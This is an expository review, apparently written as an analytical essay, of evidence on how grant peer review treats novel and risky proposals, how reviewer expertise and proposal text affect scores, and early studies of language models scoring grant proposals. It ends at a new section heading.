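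Novelty is how far a project departs from published research, risk is how uncertain its outcome is, and ambition is how much it would matter if it succeeded. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) warn against confusing novelty with risk. People tend to treat all three as one thing because great discoveries often have all of them. One of the paper's examples is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's 1984 claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which contradicted decades of medical opinion but was easy to test. Marshall and Warren found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused gastritis. The Human Genome Project was very ambitious but not very risky, because earlier advances in sequencing made success likely. A laboratory that repeats a hard experiment at which others have failed takes a risk without doing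 anything new.

Reviewers can call a proposal "risky" because the hypothesis may be false, the team may be unable to carry out the experiments, a rival may publish first, or other scientists may dismiss the result. When laboratories raced to make insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, the basic technique already existed, so the main risks were that a team would fail to carry out the experiments or that a rival would finish first.

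Most studies measure novelty with keywords. Indexers at the US National Library of Medicine label biomedical papers with terms from a fixed list, Medical Subject Headings, and a project counts as novel if it combines terms that earlier papers had not combined. Risk is harder to measure in advance, so researchers usually infer it from what a project produced. None of the studies below measures ambition separately. Azoulay and Greenblatt call their measures of risk taking "chosen ambition" in a revised abstract, but these capture how unusual or uneven a grant's results were, not how much was at stake.

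### A blind competition at a medical school

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). The researchers worked with administrators at a US medical school to turn a real grant competition into an experiment. The school asked for ideas on endocrine-related disease and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The 12 best each won $2,500 and better odds in a second round, which offered $1 million in seed grants.

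The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty. About a third had published on the disease, a third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to it. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest) for their impact on "disease care, patients, or research", so every proposal got about 14 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals and never saw one another's scores.

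Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. Evaluators who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. The researchers also compared the keywords of each evaluator's papers with those of each proposal. After adjusting for differences between proposals and in how harshly evaluators scored, they estimated that the most distant evaluator would score a proposal about 0.9 points higher than the closest one. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the gap cannot come from specialists getting worse proposals.

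Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers promoted their own topics. They think specialists notice more flaws. A proposal can therefore lose points just because its reviewers know the subject well, which is unfair if a funder sends some proposals to specialists and others to generalists.

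The researchers also ranked the proposals using only the score from each one's closest evaluator. On average, a proposal moved 32 places out of 150 from its rank in the full group, a shift they call "staggering". But if single evaluators' scores correlate at 0.2, as in the Norwegian data, noise in the scores alone would move the average proposal by about 35 places.

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 21 million earlier articles. With their main set of controls, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64). With further measures of the applicant's record, the gap was about 3.1 points (standard error 0.89). The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among less novel proposals, small increases in novelty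 were associated with higher scores. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

The novelty result is weaker than the result on distance. The researchers assigned evaluators at random but could not assign novelty, so novel proposals may also have differed from the others in quality. They controlled for the applicant's publications and citations, the topic, and features of the text such as its length and number of references, but they had those details only for the 72 proposals from within the university. Without any controls, the penalty for novelty was 0.25 points (standard error 0.20), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

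Boudreau and colleagues argue that the novel proposals had other features that raised their scores and hid the penalty for novelty. The estimated penalty generally grew as they added controls, which supports their argument. They also point out that the controls explained almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate term for every proposal did. With only 72 proposals, though, a long list of controls might do that even if it didn't capture quality. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that reviewers mark down very novel proposals, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

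The researchers think experts misread ideas beyond their knowledge because they judge them by what they already know. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that very novel projects have worse results on average. They designed the experiment so that it would not need outcome data, because the true quality of a proposal is hard to observe even after the research is done.

### How concern about risk lowers scores

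Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, studied 605 reviewers and found that the evaluation of risks dominated their judgments and was a source of disagreement between them. A reviewer's own tolerance for risk did not predict the scores, but general leniency did. A funder that wants bolder choices may therefore gain little by recruiting risk-tolerant reviewers. Gallo and Schmaling suggest working on how reviewers interpret a proposal's risks.

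The scoring scale may also penalize risk. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe an argument by Franzoni and Stephan (2023) that a single impact score conflates how valuable a result would be with how likely it is. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units and another has an 80% chance of a result worth 6. Their expected values are 5 and 4.8, so a reviewer would score them about equally, and the funder would not learn that only the first could produce a breakthrough. The NIH's definition of overall impact penalizes risk even more, because it is based on how likely a project is to have a powerful influence. A reviewer who takes this literally will give a poor score to a project that is unlikely to succeed, however large its effect might be.

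According to Franzoni and Veugelers, analyses of separate scores for each criterion show that reviewers give a proposal's approach and methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact. This may disadvantage early-stage ideas, which tend to be weakest on methods and often lack preliminary data.

Panel discussion may then add to the penalty. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, a field experiment by Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) suggests that reviewers lower their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raise them after seeing higher ones. Suppose three reviewers each give one proposal 6 out of 10, and give another 8, 6 and 4. Both average 6. If reviewers then move halfway toward the others' average when it is lower than their own score, but only a quarter of the way when it is higher, the 8 becomes 6.5 and the 4 becomes 4.75. The second proposal, on which the reviewers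 disagreed, now averages 5.75 and ranks below the first.

This asymmetry hurts novel proposals only if reviewers disagree about them more than about others, and the evidence on that is mixed. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, write that more novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. But Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for novel proposals varied no more than scores for conventional ones.

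Franzoni and Veugelers report that Feliciani and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder, comparing scores before the panel meeting with decisions after it. The study counted proposals as novel if they had new keywords, phrases or combinations. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same call. This was a reduction of about 7% to 9% relative to the average funding rate of 21.4%. The panels may have reacted more strongly to criticism, as in the field experiment, or found real flaws that individual reviewers had missed. The decisions alone don't show which explanation is right.

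### Riskier NIH grants at renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt wanted to know whether NIH panels penalize risk. They had no access to rejected applications or scores, so they studied whether the NIH renewed existing R01 grants when they came up for renewal. Their sample covers 103,164 rounds of funding between 1980 and 2015, held by 37,222 scientists. The NIH renewed 45% of these rounds.

They judged how risky a grant was from the papers that acknowledged it, using four measures:

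- Extreme tail outcomes: the gap between the grant's most and least cited papers, each ranked against papers of the same age.
- Disruption: whether later papers cite the grant's work without citing the research on which it built. The measure uses the grant's most disruptive paper.
- Pivoting: the share of keyword pairs that the scientist had not used in the previous five years.
- Standing out: the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same institute, panel and year.

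They then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, after accounting for the scientist's age, degree, gender, citations and earlier NIH funding; the institution's funding; and the year, institute and panel. In the last column of the table, they also accounted for the number and quality of papers published during the grant.

| Measure of risk taking | Drop in renewal rate for the riskiest tenth | Drop after also accounting for publications |
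|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | 9.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
| Standing out | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

On the first set of figures, the riskiest grants were about 10% to 24% less likely to win renewal, depending on the measure. Whether to adjust for publications is debatable. Panels legitimately reward productive scientists, and productivity may be linked to risk taking. But a risky project may produce fewer papers because it is risky, and adjusting for publications would then remove part of the penalty. For disruption, the adjusted penalty arises entirely because panels favored the least disruptive grants. The most disruptive tenth did slightly better than grants in the middle.

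The pattern held across NIH institutes, and the penalty stayed fairly stable over time. Panels also penalized pivots they had approved in advance. Scientists who moved into a new area as their original proposal had described still lost renewals at about the same rate as others who pivoted.

The main weakness is that Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred risk from results. A cautious project that happens to produce one hit and one ignored paper looks risky on the first measure. A grant whose papers are all highly cited looks safe, and a panel has a good reason to renew it. They also had to assume that a renewal proposal is about as risky as the work before it. Their sample left out grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures, and lacked rejected first applications. They think both omissions make their estimates of the penalty too low.

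The researchers also could not see who applied for renewal, and some scientists may have let a grant end without applying. However, the sample's 2015 renewal rate, 35.9%, was close to the NIH's published success rate for renewal applications, 34.5%, which suggests that most grantees did apply.

On most of the measures, the penalty for risk was larger for scientists in their first R01 and for those within ten years of finishing their training. It was smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although there are too few of them for a precise estimate. Azoulay and Greenblatt take the larger penalty for new investigators as a sign that panels go too far. Panels know least about new scientists, so a funder has the most to learn by letting them explore. But a panel that knows little about an applicant should also give more weight to the one grant it can examine, so reacting more strongly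 to that grant's results is not necessarily a mistake.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that more novel grants, those whose papers used more keyword pairs that had first appeared within the previous three years, won renewal more often. This advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Boudreau and colleagues found the reverse, but their evaluators read untested ideas, whereas the NIH panels could look at papers that the novel work had already produced. The studies also measured novelty differently. A keyword pair that is two years old may mark a growing field that other scientists have begun to take seriously.

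The NIH also seems to prefer ideas that have had some time to mature. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), as described by Stephan and Franzoni (2023), dated the main idea in each biomedical paper by when it first appeared in the literature. Since the 2000s, though not in the 1990s, the NIH has supported a larger share of papers built on ideas of middling age than of papers built on very new or very old ones. Franzoni and Veugelers put the favored age at 7 to 10 years. These figures compare papers rather than proposals, so they could also reflect which ideas scientists chose to send to the NIH.

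### Novel applicants at the European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC) should be among the funders least likely to penalize novelty. The European Union set it up in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research, gave its expert panels full control over whom to choose, and told them not to avoid risk. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) studies the ERC's first seven years, when it received about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400.

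In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Novel Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan measured the novelty of each applicant's earlier papers, not of the proposal. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no previous paper had cited together. Applicants with highly novel papers were less likely to win a grant, even among those with a paper in the most cited 1% of their field, so a general lack of impact does not explain the penalty. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. The published version (2025) adds that it was also larger for applicants outside top host institutions.

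The working paper used novelty as a proxy for risk, while the published paper refers only to novelty. The change is sensible given that Azoulay and Greenblatt found opposite effects for novelty and risk. The ERC study also doesn't establish what the panels disliked. A scientist whose past work was novel can submit a conventional proposal, so the panels may have reacted to the CV rather than the idea.

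Early-career applicants who were rejected at the second stage later did less research that was highly novel, apparently because of the rejection. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these scientists had learned that novelty hurts an application and were preparing a safer one. Scientists may also hold back before they apply. In a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding program, 78% said they would change their research program significantly if grant agencies' demands did not constrain them. If scientists never submit their boldest ideas, studies of submitted proposals will miss much of the effect.

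Franzoni and Veugelers list similar findings from other funders. Researchers inclined toward novel work were more likely to apply to a Swiss program for interdisciplinary and breakthrough research, but less likely to win. In France, researchers with a record of novel work were more likely to apply to programs for new areas, but no more likely to be funded. They conclude that the evidence consistently shows a disadvantage for breakthrough research. That is fair for risk, but the evidence on novelty is less consistent. They cite the penalties for risk that Azoulay and Greenblatt found, but don't mention the reward for novelty in the same data.

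### Reviewers who favor new work

Journal reviewers seem to like novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found that more novel submissions to 49 journals were more likely to be accepted. This may differ from the result of Boudreau's experiment because journal reviewers read about experiments that have already worked, while grant reviewers have to guess whether they will. The journal result is therefore evidence that scientists don't dislike new ideas in general, but they could still penalize untested ones.

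Li and Agha found that better-scored R01 grants produced more hit publications, but this is weaker evidence about how reviewers treat novel proposals, because a hit publication need not be novel. Panels could be good at picking the strongest projects within established fields and still reject many unusual ones.

### When a penalty is a mistake

Reviewers should score a proposal lower if its expected results are worse, so penalizing novel or risky proposals is an error only if those projects do better than their scores imply. The right test would be whether novel projects later have more impact than conventional projects that received the same score. Boudreau and colleagues did not track the outcomes of the proposals they studied, and the studies of the ERC and the Novo Nordisk Foundation show who won funding, but not how the losing projects would have turned out.

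Whether reviewers should favor a risky proposal also depends on what the funder wants. Suppose citations follow a lognormal distribution, and a conventional grant has the average R01's median of 116 and mean of 291. A riskier grant has the same mean but more spread (a standard deviation of log citations of 1.6 instead of 1.36), which lowers its median to about 81. The riskier grant will beat the conventional one only 43% of the time, but its chance of passing 3,000 citations is about 12 in 1,000, compared with 8 in 1,000. A reviewer who predicts the typical result will prefer the conventional grant, and a funder that cares about total citations should be indifferent. A funder looking for rare breakthroughs should choose the riskier one, so reviewers who predict typical results accurately could still lead it to the wrong choice.

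Azoulay and Greenblatt come closest to an outcome test. If panels hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants that win renewal should turn out better than the safe ones. Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often on all four measures. For extreme tail outcomes, this result reversed when they accounted for the earlier round's productivity. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a similar pattern at a UK engineering funder, where interdisciplinary teams were less likely to win grants but tended to be more successful when they did.

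Such comparisons of averages can mislead. Suppose a panel renews every grant with an expected value of at least 5, whether it is risky or safe. If the renewed safe grants are worth 5 and 6, and the renewed risky ones 5 and 9, the risky group has the higher average even though the panel applied the same standard to both. To detect a higher standard for risky grants, researchers would have to compare the weakest risky grants renewed with the weakest safe ones. The patent result is consistent with panels being too cautious, but it doesn't prove that they are.

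Some evidence suggests that reviewers' caution is partly justified. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the impact of new research declines steeply as scientists move further from their previous work. NIH panels that penalize pivoting may therefore be predicting impact correctly, at least on average. Foster and colleagues (2015) found that studies of previously unexplored chemical relationships were more likely to have high impact but also more likely to fail, so their expected reward was small. Uzzi and colleagues (2013) found that the most cited papers are mostly conventional, with a few unusual combinations. Boudreau's evaluators scored proposals in a similar way, rewarding a little novelty but marking down a lot of it.

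### The slow recognition of novel papers

How well novel work seems to do depends on how long researchers wait before counting its citations. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), whose results Franzoni and Veugelers summarize, based novelty on first-ever combinations of journals in a paper's references, as the ERC study did. Novel papers had more citations on average than other papers. They were more likely to become highly cited, but also more likely to attract few citations or none. They took longer to become highly cited, appeared in journals with lower impact factors (a measure of a journal's recent citations per article), and drew citations from a wider range of fields.

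A short citation window can make a panel biased against novel work look accurate. Suppose a conventional paper collects 50 citations in its first three years and 100 in the next twelve, while a novel one collects 20 and then 180. After three years, the panel that preferred the conventional paper seems to have been right. After fifteen years, the novel paper leads by 200 to 150. Danthi and colleagues' 2014 study of heart institute grants relied mostly on two-year windows, and the typical study that Gallo and Glisson reviewed stopped after about five years. Neither window is long enough to show a late rise. This problem affects Li and Agha's data less because their oldest grants had decades to collect citations.

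Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied published papers, so their results do not settle whether reviewers undervalue novel proposals. Some novel projects fail before they produce a paper, and reviewers have to allow for that chance. The average novel paper can therefore do better than the average conventional one even if the average novel project does worse. Still, the higher chance that a novel paper will be very highly cited is a reason for a funder that wants breakthroughs to tolerate more failures.

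Slow recognition can also affect the scores themselves. A young scientist whose novel papers are three years old will have been cited less and published in less prestigious journals than an equally good scientist who did conventional work. Franzoni and Veugelers note that the average member of an ERC early-career panel looks at more than 100 proposals per call, and suspect that many members use publication metrics as a shortcut. This could explain why the ERC's novelty penalty was larger for early-career applicants, whose papers have had the least time to gain recognition. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the penalty also applied to applicants who already had a paper in the top 1%.

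## What reviewers' expertise and the written text add to the applicant's record

Panel members who use publication metrics as a shortcut are mostly scoring the applicant's record. A score can also reflect the written argument and what the reviewer already knows about the topic and the people who work on it. How much each adds should affect whether a funder asks for long proposals and how hard it tries to match reviewers with topics.

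### Reviewers who work close to the topic

The most detailed evidence on reviewers' knowledge comes from *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024), which analyzed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals that the Novo Nordisk Foundation received between 2012 and 2018. The foundation's committee members score proposals independently before they meet. Franzoni and colleagues obtained those individual scores, whereas earlier studies of this kind had only a panel's collective judgment. They adjusted the scores for differences between funding calls and sorted them into fifths, so "one step worse" below means one fifth lower in the ranking.

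Franzoni and colleagues measured expertise separately for each pairing of a reviewer and a proposal. They used the language model BERT to convert the proposal's title and summary, and the titles and abstracts of the reviewer's earlier papers, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They scored each pairing by the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common. One endocrinologist scored 0.93 on a proposal about treating pre-diabetes in obese patients, 0.78 on one about colorectal cancer and 0.41 on one about brain disorders. The researchers counted the closest quarter of all pairings (0.829 or more) as expert evaluations.

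Only funded projects have outcomes, so the researchers used a two-stage correction developed by the economist James Heckman. The first stage estimates each proposal's chance of funding from its score, the competition in its call and other facts. The second relates scores to outcomes among the funded projects, with an extra term for how unlikely each project's funding was. A project funded despite a low estimated chance probably had merits missing from the data, and the extra term is meant to keep those merits from distorting the result.

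The correction needs a variable that affects funding but not the research itself. Franzoni and colleagues used the reviewer's workload, which ranged from 1 to 189 applications a month, because overloaded reviewers make selection noisier. Workload might not meet this requirement if busy months also brought in different kinds of projects, although the models account for the year, the type of grant and the competition. The main result for experts also held in a simpler model without the correction.

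Across all reviewers, scores predicted little. A score one step worse was associated with about 11% fewer citations, a borderline significant estimate, and scores did not significantly predict publications, field-adjusted citations, or attention in the press and online. The results were different when the researchers grouped reviewers by how close their expertise was to the topic.

| Reviewer's closeness to the proposal | Citations if the score is one step worse |
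|---|---|
| Furthest quarter | 1% more (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Second quarter | 26% fewer |
| Third quarter | 20% fewer |
| Closest quarter | 51% fewer |

These percentages are exact conversions of the coefficients. Franzoni and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, which overstates large effects. In their main comparison, for example, they report 63% fewer citations for each step worse in an expert's score, but the coefficient of −0.625 means about 46% fewer. Li and Agha estimate that an NIH panel score 20 percentile points worse goes with 27% fewer citations, so a single expert at the foundation seems to predict citations at least as well as a whole NIH panel.

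That comparison probably overstates the experts' advantage. The 2,495 evaluations of funded projects cover only about a thousand projects, and reviewers of the same project share one outcome, so the effective sample is smaller than 2,495. The foundation also chose reviewers for their competence in the area, so experts may have received more mainstream proposals, whose results are easier to foresee. Franzoni and colleagues compared each reviewer's scores with the reviewer's other scores, which removes differences in general forecasting skill but not differences between proposals.

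Non-experts' scores may also have some predictive value. When the researchers pooled the three less expert quarters, a score one step worse was associated with about 8% fewer citations, though the data are consistent with anything from 19% fewer to 5% more. The evidence that experts' scores predict more than non-experts' scores is much stronger than the evidence that non-experts' scores predict nothing.

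Reviewers who had published in Science or Nature had more influence on funding decisions, as did experts on the topic, but only the experts' scores predicted outcomes better than other reviewers' scores.

### Expert praise and expert criticism

Franzoni and colleagues also measured reviewers' errors as the gap between the fifth in which a reviewer placed a proposal and the fifth in which it ranked on later results. For citations, experts' average error was 1.92 fifths, compared with 1.65 for other reviewers. Experts made larger errors than others when they gave the best scores (2.20 against 1.97) and smaller ones when they gave the worst (0.83 against 2.10). The researchers conclude that experts are accurate when they rate proposals poorly but tend to overestimate those they rate highly.

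The finding about praise depends heavily on how the study measured error. A reviewer's score ranks a proposal against every application in its call, but only funded projects have results, so the results can rank it only against other funded projects. Suppose reviewers had perfect foresight and the foundation funded exactly the best fifth of applications. Every funded project would deserve a top score, but ranking their results against each other would still spread them evenly across five fifths, and the average error would be (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2.0. Non-experts' average error on their top scores was 1.97, so most of the apparent overestimation comes from the measure, and only the experts' extra 0.2 needs explaining.

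Differences between the projects may account for some of that 0.2. In the raw data, projects reviewed by experts had fewer citations at every score, so experts' high scores look too generous and their low scores look accurate. With controls, projects that experts placed in the top fifth received only about 8% fewer citations than those that other reviewers placed there.

The finding about criticism is based on very few cases. Experts placed only 14 of their 682 evaluations of funded projects in the worst two fifths, compared with 219 of 1,813 for other reviewers. The foundation funded the projects in those 14 evaluations despite an expert's objections, so they are an unusual group.

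If experts do overpraise work in their own areas, the reason is unclear. They might overrate their field's importance, favor proposals that fit their expectations, or promote their area on purpose. Franzoni and colleagues tested none of these explanations, though they found that experts had no general preference for novel proposals.

### Knowing the applicant's field at the NIH

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li, who co-wrote the study of 137,215 R01 grants, found that NIH reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li specified that the bias favors those projects. The benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so a funder that insists on impartial reviewers may end up with worse projects.

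Franzoni and colleagues describe how Danielle Li dealt with the lack of results for rejected proposals. For both funded and rejected applications, she looked for published articles with similar titles and judged the proposals' quality by how well those articles performed. She treated reviewers who had cited an applicant's research as familiar with it. The method misses projects that were abandoned after rejection, and the grant itself may have improved the winners' articles.

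The two studies differ on when expertise helps. In Li's data, panels whose permanent members knew the applicant's research were better at recognizing strong proposals but no better at recognizing weak ones. At the foundation, experts seemed most accurate about weak proposals. Li's study deserves more weight on this point because it includes rejected proposals, while the foundation's evidence on bad scores comes from a handful of projects that were funded despite them.

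Bias also does harm that the quality of funded projects does not reflect. Li told the American Economic Association that a field that looks "very clubby" may discourage students from minority groups or rural institutions from entering it.

Specialists score more generously in some studies and more harshly in others. The foundation's experts gave slightly better scores than other reviewers, but in Boudreau's competition, which hid the applicants' names, evaluators marked down proposals close to their own field. According to Krisch's *Tough Crowd*, Gallo and colleagues also found that the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. These results could differ because knowing a subject helps a reviewer spot flaws, while knowing the people in it may encourage leniency, and the balance may vary between funders. None of the studies separates the two effects.

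A randomized trial may soon show how much topic knowledge helps reviewers predict research results. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a design that recruits biomedical researchers whose expertise closely matches at least one proposal and loosely matches at least one other. Each researcher is randomly assigned a close or loose match and predicts the project's results. Franzoni then compares the predictions with the project's actual publications, citations, media and policy mentions, clinical collaborations and inventions. She planned at least 490 evaluations and hoped for about twice as many. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, expected the trial to run until mid-March 2026, and the trial registry still showed no results in June.

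Research on forecasting gives some reason to expect that reviewers' expertise adds little. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, collected predictions of the results of 100 social science projects and found that expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate. But their forecasters predicted the results of experiments, while grant reviewers predict how much a field will value a piece of work. People who publish in a field may be good at judging what their colleagues will value even if they cannot predict experimental results.

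Reviewers' skill as researchers may matter more when they judge a career. Italy randomly assigns the professors who evaluate candidates for academic promotion. According to *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, committees with better-published members select candidates who later receive more citations. The Italian committees assess people rather than proposals for future projects, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Novo Nordisk result on prestigious reviewers.

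### The record as a rival predictor

In the Novo Nordisk data, applicants the foundation had funded before received about 55% more citations than similar applicants it had not. When reviewers of all kinds are pooled, their scores predict a difference that large only between the worst and best fifths of proposals, which are four steps apart. A single step in an expert's score predicts a larger difference than an earlier grant does. A funder that cannot find close experts may therefore learn more from the applicant's history than from the reviewers, although part of the 55% may come from people, equipment and data that the earlier grant paid for.

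In the study of mental health institute grants, earlier productivity also predicted citation impact, while panels' scores did not. But comparing scores with the applicant's record only among funded grants is biased against the scores, because range restriction weakens their correlation with citations more than it weakens the record's.

This distortion can be large. Suppose that, among all applicants, scores and records each correlate with later citations at 0.3, and with each other at 0.3. The funder then supports the fifth of applicants with the best scores. If scores, records and citations all follow bell curves, the standard deviation of scores among the winners is 0.47 times that among all applicants. Among the winners, scores correlate with citations at only 0.15, while records correlate with them at 0.25. An analyst who had data only on the funded grants would conclude that the record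 is a much better predictor, although the two were equally good for choosing among applicants.

Funders also have a reason to prefer scores even if the record predicts citations better. Ranking applicants by past citations gives money to people who are already well cited, and the money helps them get cited again. The ranking would then look accurate partly because of its own effects, and newcomers would have no way to prove it wrong.

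### Judging without the proposal, or without the name

*Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) describes how the Dutch Research Council tested what the text adds by withholding it from some reviewers. In a 2018 competition for early-career grants of €800,000, the council's social science and humanities panels assessed 182 applications. The council also recruited 41 "shadow" panelists to score the same applications. About half of these panelists, chosen at random, saw only the applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary of the project, while the rest also read the full proposal. The regular panelists read everything and made the real decisions.

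The researchers took pairs of applications that the same shadow panelist had scored and checked how often a regular panelist ranked them in the same order. Guessing would match the shadow panelist's order 50% of the time.

| Part of the application that panelists scored | Agreement when the shadow panelist read the full proposal | Agreement when the shadow panelist saw only the CV and summary |
|---|---|---|
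| Overall | 58.9% | 55.2% |
| Applicant's CV | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Proposed research | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Usefulness to society and the economy | 52.6% | 53.0% |

The 3.7-point gap in overall agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Simsek and colleagues suggest that the effort of writing and reviewing proposals may not help funders choose the most promising science.

The experiment is too weak to support much confidence in that suggestion. In the researchers' model, a panelist's score is the quality of the CV plus the quality of the proposal plus random error. A panelist without the proposal guesses the proposal's quality from the CV. Suppose that the two qualities are equally variable but unrelated, so that the proposal contains a great deal of new information, and that both groups of panelists make errors of the same size. Those errors must be large to match the 58.9% agreement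 between panelists who read both documents. The model then predicts about 58% agreement when one panelist has no proposal, a drop of only one point. The experiment could not have detected that drop, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 4.7 points.

Panelists who had both read the full proposals agreed on which research plan was better only 53.4% of the time, and they agreed more often about CVs. If panelists' opinions of the research plans mostly cancel out and their opinions of the CVs do not, the CVs will dominate the final ranking even when the two carry equal weight, as they did under the council's rules. The experiment did not follow the projects to their results, so it cannot show which part of an application better predicts impact.

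Other experiments have changed the applicant's name but kept the text. According to The Scientist's *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review*, researchers gave 48 funded NIH proposals invented names that suggested a white man, a Black man, a white woman or a Black woman, and sent them to several hundred scientists. The scores showed no race or gender bias. Patricia Devine, a co-author of the study, said that bias is real but may not appear in this part of the process. Because all 48 proposals had won funding, the experiment provides little evidence about weaker applications. It also did not test whether a famous name helps.

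In an older study, published in 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold reported that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores for the Swedish Medical Research Council's 1994 postdoctoral fellowships. They were able to obtain the scores because Swedish law gives the public access to official documents. Their study was observational and concerned another country two decades earlier, so the two findings could both be right.

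None of this evidence shows whether hiding names makes scores more predictive. Boudreau's competition and the panels that Pier and colleagues filmed also hid or altered names, but neither study compared the scores with later results. Hiding the name removes prejudice and favoritism along with useful information about the applicant's skill, so it could make scores more or less predictive.

The written text can be a flawed guide because reviewers may reward its style. *The effect of writing style on success in grant applications* links several wording features in abstracts, project descriptions and CVs to better scores. AI writing tools may be making such features less informative. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5% of proposals now score below a 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. They argue that,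 because of AI-assisted writing, a proposal's form no longer reflects its scientific substance. More generous reviewers or stronger applicants could also explain the change. If Bulla and Mikula are right, though, reviewers will have to rely more on the applicant's record or on their own knowledge.

### Language models that read only the text

Researchers can also measure what the text contains by giving language models a proposal without the applicant's name or CV. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality*, used 142 of the Swedish fellowship applications from 1994. They removed personal information, had six medium-sized models each score every proposal five times, and averaged each model's scores. They compared the models' ranking with the reviewers' using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are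 unrelated.

The average correlation between the models' scores and the reviewers' scores was 0.22. The highest, 0.33, came from Google's Gemma 3 27B when it read only titles and summaries. Using full proposals gave no clear improvement, and Sandström and Thelwall call the scores pattern-based guesses rather than evaluations. For comparison, the scores of two human panels correlated at 0.62, though only 26 applications had gone to two panels. The models' scores for the applicant's competence also tended to agree weakly with the reviewers' scores, although the models had no CV to read. Better-regarded applicants may choose topics and methods that reviewers like, so the text may partly repeat information already in the applicant's record.

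In a September 2026 study, Thelwall and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,267 UK proposals and six models. Gemma 3 27B again did best. Its scores, averaged over ten differently worded prompts, correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average score and at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, while reviewers correlated with one another at 0.24. If reviewers agree only because they all partly perceive the same quality, one reviewer's score correlates with that shared judgment at √0.24 = 0.49 and the model's at 0.19 / 0.49 = 0.39, so the model captures the shared judgment about four fifths as well as a single reviewer does. It did much worse at matching the later panelists (0.14, against 0.38 among the panelists themselves).

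Both studies probably understate what language models can do. The models in the UK study received only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while reviewers read the whole application. Confidentiality and cost also limited the researchers to models that a funder can run on its own computers, which are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

Neither study compared the models' scores with later impact. A model that matched reviewers perfectly would predict citations as weakly as they do, and one that disagreed with them might predict better or worse. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses a language model to look for weak proposals, but rejects a proposal at that stage only if two human experts also judge it weak. This protects applicants from the model's mistakes but doesn't show how the rejected projects would have turned out.

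Thelwall and colleagues mention one study that did use outcomes. It found that older machine-learning methods could predict several measures of later success for projects proposed to Fermilab, a US physics laboratory. The study did not compare those predictions with expert scores, so it cannot show whether these methods would have chosen better than reviewers.

The Swedish applications would suit a direct comparison, since the applicants have had more than thirty years to publish and the reviewers' scores are public. The main danger is that a model's training data may include the later papers and so reveal which applicants succeeded. Sandström and Thelwall think this is unlikely to have affected their results, because models can rarely report basic facts about individual articles. A stronger model might be able to, so a fair test would need one whose training data ended before the projects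 produced their results.

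## Average scores compared with lone supporters, disagreement and authors' own rankings

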